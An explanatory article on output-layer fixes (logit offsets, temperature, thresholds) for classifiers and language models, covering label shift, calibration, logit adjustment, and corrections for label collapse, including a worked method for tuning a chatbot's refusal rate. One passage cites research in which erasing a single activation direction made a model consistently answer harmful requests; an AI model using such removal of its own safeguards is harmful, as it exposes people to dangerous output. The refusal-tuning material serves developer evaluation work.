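# What label-shift and calibration research shows about output-layer fixes to AI behaviour

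## What an output-layer fix is

An output-layer fix changes a neural network's raw scores, the probabilities computed from them, or the cut-off that turns a probability into a decision, and leaves all earlier computation unchanged. Statisticians have used such corrections for decades on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes such as sick and healthy. Language models end in the same kind of layer, so a developer can apply the same corrections to them, for instance to make a chatbot refuse fewer requests or stop it favouring one answer option. Researchers know fairly precisely when such a correction works on a classifier, but how much of that knowledge applies to language models depends on what the developer wants to change.

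### One prompt, from text to token

Suppose a user gives a language model a lukewarm film review and asks whether it is positive, negative or mixed. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network in turn updates these vectors, using information from the rest of the text. The vectors between input and output are the model's internal representation. Finally, the network multiplies the last token's vector by a large matrix to produce one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

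The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum over all tokens:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the logits of "positive", "negative" and "mixed" are 2, 1 and 0, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs.

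Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) measure this difference between pairs of label words to find models that give the same label whatever the input.

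### Three operations on the output

An output-layer fix acts after the logits exist and before the software commits to a token or a class. It can add an offset, divide by a temperature or move a threshold. On the film review the three have these effects (percentages rounded):

| Operation | "positive" | "negative" | "mixed" | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; take the most probable | 67% | 24% | 9% | positive |
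| Add 1.5 to the logit of "negative" | 36% | 59% | 5% | negative |
| Divide all logits by a temperature of 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | positive |
| Answer "negative" whenever it exceeds 20% | 67% | 24% | 9% | negative |

A fixed offset is the same for every input. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learn one offset for each token in the vocabulary and add these offsets to the logits at every step, regardless of the prompt or what the model has written so far.

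A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The ranking of the options never changes, so a classifier that always takes the top class gives the same answers with different confidence. When software draws tokens at random, temperature does change the output because unlikely tokens become more or less frequent, and many users know it as a setting for making generated text more or less varied. Temperature scaling uses the same arithmetic to make the stated probabilities match how often the model is right. A statistician fits the temperature on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training.

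A threshold changes the decision made from the probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. With two options, answering "yes" whenever its probability exceeds T gives the same decisions as adding an offset of log((1 − T)/T) to the logit of "yes" and choosing the option with the larger logit. For a threshold of 20%, the offset is log 4, or about 1.39. The two methods are no longer equivalent if the software samples its answer after applying the offset, because the offset then changes only the odds of each answer, while a threshold still determines which answer is given.

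Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues the network's training on new examples, which changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine every layer's computation. Activation editing keeps the weights but alters the internal vectors while the model runs. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) cites a well-known case in which researchers erased a single direction from a model's internal activations, and the model then consistently answered harmful requests. Both methods can affect different prompts differently, whereas a fixed offset adds the same amount to the "refuse" score whether the prompt comes from a chemistry pupil or a bomb-maker. Any difference between the two prompts' scores after the offset must already have been present in their logits.

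That limitation also means that the fix needs no training run or access to the weights, and that an auditor can read the change as a list of numbers. But customers don't always have access to the output layer. Cohen and colleagues point to logit-bias controls in major hosted services, but some providers have been removing related controls. According to the documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for calling commercial models, GPT-6 and later models don't support setting the temperature or returning token log-probabilities. The documentation of LiteLLM, a similar tool, lists an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Fable 5.1. The providers of such models can still apply every operation in the table, but their customers may only be able to change the prompts.

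### When the mix of cases changes

Much of the theory concerns label shift, in which the class frequencies p(y) change but the class-conditional distribution p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. For example, a clinic uses a model to flag patients who may have an infection. In an ordinary month 10% of its patients have the infection, and in winter 20% do. This share is the prior, the frequency of a class before anyone considers the particular patient. The symptoms within each class don't change. In both seasons, 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones cough.

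The probability that a coughing patient is infected does change. Of 1,000 patients in the ordinary month, 80 infected and 180 healthy ones cough, so the probability is 31%. In winter, 160 infected and 160 healthy patients cough, so it is 50%. A model trained in the ordinary month still gives 31% in winter. The whole error comes from the change in the prior, so an offset computed from the old and new shares of infected patients removes it without retraining.

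Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia model that was trained on data with 0.1% positive cases and then, one January, flags 5% of patients. They suspect the true share is even higher, because a classifier trained on the old, lower rate should underestimate the disease when the X-ray is ambiguous.

Under covariate shift, by contrast, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input, p(y|x), does not. Suppose the clinic predicts a disease of old age from a patient's age, and a retirement home opens next door. Patients are now older on average and more of them are sick, but a 75-year-old runs the same risk as before. The model's predictions are still right, and an offset meant to account for the extra sick patients would make them wrong. The share of sick patients rises in both examples,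 so a clinic can't identify the type of shift from that figure alone. According to Lipton and colleagues, label shift suits problems in which the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift suits those in which the input causes the class.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The clinic's model met this standard in the ordinary month, when 31% of the patients it gave a 31% probability of infection were infected. It failed in winter, although its weights had not changed. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the population, so good calibration in one population may be weak evidence of good calibration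 in another.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Say a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then makes 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

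A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. In the ordinary month, a program that declared every patient healthy with 90% confidence would be right 90% of the time and have an ECE of zero, but it would never find an infection. It lacks discrimination, the ability of the scores to separate cases that call for different treatment. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With two classes, applying a fixed offset or a temperature cannot change the AUROC, because both leave the patients in the same order.

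In work on language models, discrimination often means separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026), on decision models for Indonesian regional languages, warns that a model can be well calibrated on average and still rank its errors poorly. The most accurate model is also not necessarily the best at calibration or discrimination. In the tests of open models in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), Gemma 4 31B was the most accurate, but the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B had the best discrimination (AUROC) and calibration (ECE).

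### A short history

Correcting a classifier for a changed prior is an old idea; Lipton and colleagues found a forerunner of their own method in epidemiology from 1966. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, already called the formula for known priors "well-known". They added a procedure that estimates the new priors from unlabelled data while adjusting the outputs. They had met the problem while trying to classify pixels from remote-sensing data, as Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) later recalled in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern networks' confidence was often well above their accuracy, and introduced temperature scaling, a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, which dates from 1999. A year later, Lipton and colleagues introduced black-box shift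 estimation, which works out the new class shares from a model's predicted labels and its known pattern of mistakes. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, showed that good calibration is a large part of what makes the 2002 procedure work. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (first posted in 2020), revived the idea of offsetting a model's logits according to class priors, for data in which a few classes supply most of the examples. Similar corrections for language models followed. Guo and Yuan compare several that subtract a reference value from the log-odds between two label words, and Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, test prior correction on models that return probabilities over a list of options.

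### From classes to behaviours

The vocabulary is easiest to apply to a language model when the model is used as a classifier. Iqbal and colleagues imagine a bank that uses a model to route customer messages by topic and sends a message to a human whenever the model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint, but after an outage four in ten are. The problem is the same as the clinic's in winter, except that nobody trained the model on the bank's messages, so there is no training prior to correct from. Iqbal and colleagues instead use an "implicit prior", the average of the model's predictions over a sample of messages.

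The analogy is harder to apply to a behaviour such as refusing. Jain and colleagues make refusal much like a class by putting a special marker token at the start of every refusal during fine-tuning, and a different one at the start of every ordinary answer. At run time, the probability of the refusal marker serves as a score that can be adjusted with an offset or compared with a threshold. In their example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model corrects the false premise if the threshold is low and names a year if it is high. An unmodified chatbot has no such marker. Its refusals may begin with "Sorry", "I" or "Unfortunately", and "I" also begins many helpful answers. Lowering the logit of "Sorry" may only change the wording of a refusal.

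Length adds to the difficulty because a response is a series of draws, each of which changes the text the next one depends on, whereas a classifier gives one output per input. *AdaPCLA* (2026) describes a method for generating synthetic patient records step by step and cautions that correcting the prior of each medical code at each step does not by itself produce the right distribution over whole records.

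A chatbot's probabilities also mean something different from those of the clinic's model. The clinic's 30% is an estimate about the patient, which can turn out to be wrong. If a chatbot has a 30% probability of beginning a refusal, about 30 of every 100 replies sampled for that prompt will start that way. That probability indicates whether the chatbot should refuse only if someone has trained or checked the score for that purpose.

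A label-shift correction responds to a change in class frequencies, so the size of the offset is a matter of fact. A developer who finds that a chatbot refuses too often is usually seeing the same mix of prompts as before and wants different replies to them. The closest precedent in the classifier literature is logit adjustment, which also doesn't assume that class frequencies have changed. Menon and colleagues change the goal from making the fewest errors overall to minimising the average of the classes' error rates, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The offset follows from that goal. A developer adjusting refusals also has to choose a goal, such as a tolerable rate of wrongly refused requests, but this requires a judgement about which prompts deserve a refusal, which can't be derived from class frequencies.

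## When a fixed offset can repair a wrong choice

A fixed offset can correct an error that is the same on every input. A change in the prior causes this kind of error, which follows from Bayes' rule, the formula relating the probability of a class given an input to the probability of the input given the class.

### Deriving the correction

Call the population that supplied the training data "old" and the one in which the model now works "new". For any class y and input x, Bayes' rule gives:

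p_old(y|x) = p_old(x|y) × p_old(y) / p_old(x)

p_new(y|x) = p_new(x|y) × p_new(y) / p_new(x)

Statisticians call p(y|x) the posterior, the probability of the class once the input is known. The derivation in Saerens and colleagues now assumes label shift, so p(x|y) is the same in both lines. Dividing the second line by the first removes it:

p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] × [p_old(x) / p_new(x)]

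The last factor doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves the old posterior multiplied by the ratio of the new prior to the old prior. Every class must have occurred in the old population, since otherwise the formula divides by zero.

To apply the result to a model, one must also assume that the model's output equals the old posterior, which requires calibrated scores. Taking logarithms then gives:

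z_new(y) = z_old(y) + log p_new(y) − log p_old(y)

The correction does not depend on the input x, so it is a fixed offset. Computing it requires knowing or estimating the new prior.

At the clinic, the share of infected patients rises from 10% to 20% in winter. The offset is log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for "infected" and log(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 for "healthy", which together raise the log-odds of infection by 0.81. A coughing patient's log-odds in the ordinary month are log(80/180) = −0.81, so the offset brings them to zero. That is a probability of 50%, which is the true winter figure. For a patient without a cough, the same offset raises the probability from 2.7% to 5.9%, which is also correct.

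The correction can be large. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit as many sick people as healthy ones. Suppose a model trained on such a study gives someone a 90% probability of a disease that 1% of the public has. The correction divides the odds of 9 to 1 by 99, which lowers the probability to about 8%. This assumes that the researchers chose participants only by whether they were sick. If they had recruited mainly severe cases, p(x|y) would differ between the study and the public, and the offset would be wrong.

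Saerens and colleagues also trained a small network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested it on sets in which one class made up from 10% to 90% of the cases. Correcting with the true priors raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% at one end of the range and from 88.5% to 92.0% at the other. When the class made up 40% to 60% of the cases, the correction changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. An offset changes the model's choice only on inputs whose log-odds lie between the old cut-off and the new one, and few inputs lie between them when the prior changes only slightly.

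### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment applies the same arithmetic to a different goal, a low average of the classes' error rates, known as the balanced error. That goal treats all classes as equally common, so the "new" prior is the same for every class and drops out of the comparison. Menon and colleagues choose the class with the largest value of

z_y − τ log π_y

where π_y is the share of class y in the training data and τ (tau) sets the strength of the adjustment. With τ = 1, this is prior correction to equal class shares.

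In the clinic example, reducing the balanced error increases the total number of mistakes. In the ordinary month, even a coughing patient is more likely to be healthy than infected, so a model that picks the more likely class never flags anyone. It misclassifies only 10% of patients, but its balanced error is 50% because it misses every infection. With τ = 1, the offset raises the score for "infected" by 2.20 relative to "healthy", and the model flags every patient who coughs. It now misses 20% of the infected and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy, for a balanced error of 20%, but total mistakes rise from 100 to 200 per 1,000 patients.

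Menon and colleagues show that logit adjustment with τ = 1 is Fisher consistent for the balanced error. This means that if the model has learned the exact class probabilities, as it could in principle from unlimited data, no classifier has a lower balanced error than the adjusted one. A real network learns imperfect probabilities from limited data, so another value of τ may work better. Dividing the adjusted scores by τ gives z_y/τ − log π_y and doesn't change their order, so choosing τ = 2 gives the same predictions as applying a temperature of 2 and then the full offset.

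*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) tested different strengths of a related method that puts the adjustment into the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. On most of the datasets, a strength other than 1 worked best. The paper also found that a misplaced cut-off explains only part of the poor performance on rare classes. A standard network trained on ImageNet-LT, an image collection with a few common classes and many rare ones, was only about half as accurate on new images from the rare classes as on the training images. An offset applied after training can't improve what the network has learned about how rare classes look.

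Menon and colleagues tested logit adjustment on four such "long-tailed" image datasets. In their versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most common class has 100 times as many examples as the rarest. The table gives the balanced error in percent, where lower is better. The best-strength columns are somewhat optimistic because they show the best value each method reached.

| Dataset | No correction | Rescaled weights, best strength | Offset, τ = 1 | Offset, best τ | Adjustment during training, τ = 1 |
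|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.2 | 21.5 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.6 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 57.9 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 49.6 | 48.9 |
| iNaturalist | 38.7 | 34.1 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |

The offset helped on all four datasets, but by very different amounts. With the best τ, it removed 30% of the balanced error on CIFAR-10-LT but only 6% on CIFAR-100-LT, where the model still got more than half of the cases wrong.

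### Adding or multiplying

The rescaled weights in the table are the main alternative to an offset. Each class has its own weight vector in the matrix that produces the logits. Common classes often have longer weight vectors and therefore larger logits. Rescaling divides each logit by a chosen power of the length of its class's weight vector.

One weakness of dividing logits is that a positive divisor can't change their sign. Suppose a common class has a logit of 1 and a rare one has −0.5. Dividing the rare class's logit by 0.1 gives −5, which puts it further behind, and no other positive divisor would put it ahead. Logit adjustment instead subtracts the natural log of each class's share of the training data. If the shares are 90% and 10%, the logits become 1.11 and 1.80, so the rare class ranks first.

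Whether the method works also depends on how the network was trained. Menon and colleagues trained the same network with two standard optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, common classes got longer weight vectors. With Adam, the lengths were either unrelated to class frequency or shorter for common classes, so dividing by them could not correct the imbalance.

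There is a stronger case for rescaling logits, rather than adding an offset, when data are limited. *Multiplicative Logit Adjustment Approximates Neural-Collapse-Aware Decision Boundary Adjustment* (Hasegawa and Sato, 2024) multiplies each logit by a negative power of the class's number of training examples. The method starts from neural collapse, a pattern in which long training draws all the training examples of a class towards a single point in the network's internal space. New examples scatter more widely around that point for rare classes, so those classes need wider regions. Multiplication widens the region by a fixed angle, whereas the effect of an offset also depends on the length of the input's internal vector. Multiplication matched or beat the offset on three image datasets and one tabular dataset. In these tests, all the class weight vectors had the same length from the start,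 so the optimiser could not distort them. The guarantee for offsets applies to exact probabilities, so a developer with a finite dataset has reason to test both methods.

### One cut-off for every input

A developer can calculate the offsets from class frequencies or learn them from labelled examples. Learning them can work only if some set of fixed offsets would put the classes in the right order. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a set exists.

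They compare the model's logits with ideal scores, the logarithms of the true class probabilities for each input. Only differences between classes affect the order, so for two classes u and v the correction needed on input x is:

Δ(x) = [ideal score of u − ideal score of v] − [logit of u − logit of v]

A problem is class-separable if each class c has a fixed number a_c such that Δ(x) = a_u − a_v for every input x and every pair of classes u and v. Adding these numbers to the logits then ranks the classes in the best possible order on every input. Under label shift, a model whose posteriors were exact before the shift meets this condition, because the correction it needs for each class is the change in that class's log prior.

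An offset can also succeed when the needed correction varies, because choosing the right class doesn't require exact scores. After the offset, u beats v whenever a_u − a_v is greater than z_v − z_u, the original lead of v over u. Each input on which u should win sets a lower limit on a_u − a_v, and each input on which v should win sets an upper limit. If u should win on an input where v leads by 2, and v should win on another where it leads by only 1, a_u − a_v would have to be both more than 2 and less than 1. No fixed offset can satisfy both limits, and Wang and colleagues call such a pair of classes contradictory. With three or more classes, the limits for different pairs must also be compatible, because a_u − a_w is the sum of a_u − a_v and a_v − a_w.

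Their example is a classifier trained on many more cats than leopards. It labels three photographs "cat": a clear one of a leopard, one of a distant and partly hidden leopard, and one of a cat. The table extends the example with the lead of "cat" in logits for each photograph and the effect of two possible offsets in favour of "leopard".

| Photograph | Cat / leopard, original | Lead of "cat" | Leopard after offset of 0.5 | Leopard after offset of 1 |
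|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leopard | 56% / 44% | 0.24 | 56% | 68% |
| Distant leopard | 70% / 30% | 0.85 | 41% | 54% |
| Cat | 67% / 33% | 0.71 | 45% | 57% |

An offset of 0.5 corrects the clear leopard and keeps the cat correct, but still misses the distant leopard. An offset of 1 finds both leopards but mislabels the cat as a leopard. The distant leopard needs an offset above 0.85 and the cat needs one below 0.71, so no single offset gets all three right. Changing the temperature doesn't help either, because it never changes the order of the scores.

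### Evidence from ten-class shortlists

Wang and colleagues built a correction called REPAIR, which combines a learned offset for each class with a term that depends on the input. This term compares the model's ten highest-scoring classes, using features such as the gaps between their scores and ranks, how common each class is and, on some datasets, how similar the classes are.

The first test used artificial data with 100 classes. An error counted as fixable if the right class was in the top ten but not first. When the scores had only a constant bias for each class, the learned offsets alone and REPAIR each corrected 17% of the fixable errors. This share is low even though offsets suffice in this case, probably because the artificial classes overlap, so even the best possible order puts the wrong class first on many inputs. The researchers then chose 15 pairs of a rare and a common class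 and randomly pushed the two scores in each pair apart or together, so that the pairs needed contradictory cut-offs. The offsets alone then corrected 18% of the fixable errors, and REPAIR corrected 42%.

The nine real benchmarks cover images, text and rare diseases. The figures below are percentage accuracies on inputs whose correct class was in the top ten. "Frequency offset" means logit adjustment with a tuned strength.

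| Benchmark | No correction | Frequency offset | Learned offset | REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 47.0 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| ImageNet-LT (objects) | 54.4 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| Places-LT (scenes) | 44.7 | 44.5 | 45.1 | 45.5 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 58.1 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| MASSIVE (user requests) | 55.3 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| HuffPost-LT (news topics) | 66.5 | 66.6 | 66.1 | 67.0 |
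| Few-NERD (types of name) | 37.1 | 38.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 |
| GMDB (rare diseases, from faces) | 64.0 | 70.6 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| RareBench (rare diseases, from text) | 59.4 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 85.6 |

REPAIR beat the learned offsets by at most 0.4 points on the three image benchmarks and GoEmotions, all of which Wang and colleagues class as separable or nearly separable. The gain was between 0.8 and 1.8 points on MASSIVE, HuffPost-LT, Few-NERD and GMDB. On RareBench it was 19.4 points, but only 32 test cases had the right disease in the top ten, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 31 points. The RareBench classifier had also been trained on photographs of faces but was tested on lists of symptoms.

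The gap between 0.4 and 0.8 points is too small to divide the benchmarks into two kinds with much confidence. A more direct test is to measure how much the cut-offs for each rare class vary from input to input. On GMDB, REPAIR's gain was largest for the classes whose cut-offs varied most, as the theory predicts, while on iNaturalist it was small throughout. The table is still fairly encouraging about offsets, because a plain offset achieved most of the gain on ImageNet-LT and GMDB, where correction made a large difference.

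The Places-LT classifier had no frequency bias left to correct because it had been trained with extra weight on rare classes. The frequency offset made it slightly worse. Rescaling its weights cut accuracy from 44.7% to 19.7% overall and to zero on the common classes.

Overall accuracy can also hide which classes the correction makes worse. In the slides for their paper, Menon and colleagues describe the trade as sacrificing a little accuracy on common classes for gains on rare ones. The sacrifice was larger than that in Wang and colleagues' test on ImageNet-LT, where the frequency offset raised accuracy on rare classes from 47.4% to 59.5% but lowered it on common ones from 76.7% to 68.1%. On GMDB, accuracy rose 16 points on rare classes with no loss on common ones.

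An offset also reorders the options below the top one. For one GMDB patient with Kabuki syndrome, the model ranked Kabuki eighth and the similar CHARGE syndrome fifth. The frequency offset moved Kabuki up to first but CHARGE down to seventh, although a doctor would want to consider both. REPAIR ranked them first and second.

### What the logits don't contain

REPAIR outperforms a fixed offset because it uses more of the information in the scores. In the artificial test, the gaps between the top ten scores gave clues about which way the researchers had pushed a pair, and a fixed offset cannot use those clues. But a correction that uses only the logits cannot distinguish the chemistry pupil's question from the bomb-maker's if both produce identical logits. A fixed rule will refuse both or neither, and a rule that refuses at random will refuse both equally often.

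Exact ties are rare, but the same limit applies on average to inputs with similar scores. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) studies yes-or-no decisions made from a single score. It proves that the best rule using only the score is to replace each score with the true share of positive cases among inputs with that score, then apply a threshold set by how serious each kind of mistake is. If that share never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold on the original score works equally well.

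A hate-speech filter might score 100 posts at 50% each, when the true probability is 90% for half of them and 10% for the other half. The score is perfectly calibrated, because we would expect 50 of the posts to be hate speech. Yet any rule based only on this score would make about 50 mistakes, while a rule that could tell the two halves apart would make about 10. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the spread of true probabilities among items with the same score the grouping loss.

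A study tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. One of the simplest ways of recalibrating the models' output scores improved decisions more than the four other methods tested, including two more advanced ones. This suggests that the scores alone could offer little further improvement. Retraining just the last layer, which takes the model's internal vectors as input, improved decisions further. Some of the distinctions needed to filter hate speech were therefore present inside the models but missing from their output scores.

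A language model typically outputs many thousands of logits, all computed from one final internal vector of a few thousand numbers. Someone who has all the logits and the matrix that produced them can usually recover that vector. A correction that uses all the logits can therefore use almost everything in the vector, including differences between prompts that don't show up in the "refuse" score. But no function of the logits can restore a distinction that is missing from the vector.

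### A check to run before choosing an offset

A developer can check for contradictory cut-offs with a set of labelled prompts, some that call for the behaviour and some that don't. The developer records the gap between the behaviour's logit and its alternative's logit for each prompt, then checks whether a single cut-off separates the two groups.

Suppose a model refuses a prompt whenever its refusal logit is larger than its answer logit. Three harmful prompts have gaps (refusal logit minus answer logit) of 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1, and three harmless ones have gaps of −0.8, 0.6 and 1.2. The model wrongly refuses two of the harmless prompts. Any threshold between 1.2 and 1.9 separates the groups, so subtracting 1.5 from the refusal logit corrects both mistakes and causes no new ones. But another harmless prompt, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, might have a gap of 2.2. The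 developer would have to subtract more than 2.2 for the model to answer it, and the model would then also answer the harmful prompt with a gap of 1.9.

Real prompts will usually overlap somewhat, and the AUROC measures how much. In the example with seven prompts, the harmful prompt has the larger gap in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. The prompts that are out of order are worth rereading, since some may be mislabelled.

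Error rates alone can't replace this check. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, failed to refuse 37.3% of harmful prompts and wrongly refused only 1.2% of harmless ones. With those rates, an offset in favour of refusing seems useful, and it would work well if most of the harmful prompts that got through were just below the cut-off and most harmless ones were far below it. If both groups were about equally far below the cut-off, the offset would block harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones.

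The recorded gap must also predict the model's actual behaviour. The same study used the log-probability of the opening "I can't" as a refusal score, and this score predicted actual refusals with an AUROC of 0.764. With a score this imprecise, the two groups' scores may overlap even if the model distinguishes the groups, so the developer should try other openings before giving up on an offset.

If the overlap remains, the next step is to sort the prompts by type, such as programming or chemistry, and look for a cut within each type. If each type has a clean cut but the cuts are in different places, the developer needs a correction that varies with the input. If harmful and harmless prompts are still mixed within a type, moving the cut only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, and improvement requires information that the gap doesn't contain.

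## Testing offsets on language models that favour one label

A developer who uses a language model as a classifier often puts a few labelled examples in the prompt before the input to be labelled. Some models favour one label, such as "positive" or "unsafe", whatever the input is. If this bias is about the same for every input, a fixed offset can remove it, but the developer first has to estimate how large the bias is.

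### Where the bias comes from

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, favours labels that are frequent among the examples, labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. When a small version of GPT-3 classified film reviews after three positive examples and then one negative example, it answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time. With another prompt, reversing the order of two examples cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. On a dataset of encyclopedia topics in which every class was equally common, the model predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

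These biases typically shift the scores for all inputs in the same direction. For one film-review prompt, raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have given an accuracy of 94%. The model's scores separated good reviews from bad ones, but the 50% threshold was too low.

### Three estimates of the offset

Zhao and colleagues found the 68% threshold with labelled reviews. Their method, contextual calibration, needs none. It replaces the new input with a string that should carry no information, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give both labels 50%, but in their example GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the largest result. In logarithms, with x for the input and C for the rest of the prompt:

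score(y) = log p(y | x, C) − log p(y | "N/A", C)

With two labels, this moves the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. On a test of classifying news by topic, with no examples in the prompt, the method raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9%. The name comes from zeroing a weighing scale before use, not from calibration in the statistical sense.

Pointwise mutual information scoring addresses a different cause of bias. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out that a model spreads its probability over every possible wording of an answer, including wordings that aren't among the options. When asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, for example, the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub", which isn't on the list, takes much of the probability. They score each option by comparing its probability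 after the question with its probability after a short generic phrase, in this case "? the answer is:".

score(y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | generic phrase)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001% after the phrase and 0.1% after the question, while "puddle" goes from 0.1% to 0.5%. "Puddle" is still the more probable answer, but the question made it only 5 times as likely and made "whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely, so "whirlpool bath" gets the higher score. With the largest GPT-3, using this score raised accuracy on the science questions in OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on those in ARC-Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

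Both methods depend on a neutral prompt, which can be hard to find. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, give the example of a task in which the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. If the developer replaces both with "N/A", the two texts match, and the model leans towards "yes" for that reason. On this task, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. Batch calibration uses real inputs instead. It averages each label's log-probability over a batch of M unlabelled inputs and subtracts the average:

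score(y) = log p(y | x, C) − (1/M) Σ_i log p(y | x_i, C)

This raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy across 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results.

### Five models and 20 pairs of labels

In October 2026, Guo and Yuan compared the three corrections on models with what they call label collapse, an extreme form of the bias in which a model gives nearly every input the same label. They tested five models with eight or nine billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base generate text one token at a time. LLaDA-8B-Base, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and iLLaDA-8B-Base are diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several rounds.

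The 20 pairs of label words ranged from positive/negative and safe/unsafe to circle/square. For ten of the pairs, the researchers used the same film reviews as examples and changed only the labels, so that a good review might be "kind" and a bad one "cruel". They also varied the number and order of the examples. Each combination of these choices was one condition, with 200 test inputs, half from each class.

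Their diagnostic is the log-odds of the two label words at the point where the model has to answer:

sep(x) = log [p(first label | x) / p(second label | x)]

In a working classifier, the log-odds are mostly positive for one class and mostly negative for the other, while in a collapsed one they have the same sign for almost every input. Guo and Yuan flagged a condition when the log-odds were more than 3 from zero (odds of about 20 to 1). Of the flagged conditions, 92.5% also showed collapse in the generated answers, and the rule caught 84.7% of all collapsed conditions.

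Every model collapsed on some label pairs. With circle/square, all five answered "circle" almost regardless of the examples. With safe/unsafe, Qwen3.5 and iLLaDA answered "safe" for at most 3% of inputs, whatever the number and order of the examples. Strong/weak was the only pair that worked for all five models. In 73% of the collapsed combinations of model and label pair, the model already favoured the same label before it saw any examples. Word frequency was a poor predictor of which label a model would favour. The models favoured the more common word in only 7 of the 14 cases in which the frequencies differed clearly.

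The researchers compared the corrections in 86 conditions with eight examples each. In 45 of those conditions, the model had collapsed, meaning it gave one label at least 80% of the time.

| Correction | Value subtracted from the log-odds | Collapsed conditions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds for content-free inputs | 16 of 45 |
| Mutual information | Log-odds for the same input without examples | 4 of 45 |
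| Batch calibration | Mean log-odds over the test inputs | Balance in 45, accuracy in 36 |

Contextual calibration often failed because the content-free inputs showed only part of the bias. If the average log-odds are 6 and those for "N/A" are 2.5, subtracting 2.5 leaves an average of 3.5, and the model still gives the same label nearly every time. Guo and Yuan calculated how much of the bias these inputs showed in the 38 most severe conditions. Contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 conditions where they showed less than 55% of it, but repaired 4 of the 5 where they showed at least 80%. It also harmed 2 of the 41 healthy conditions.

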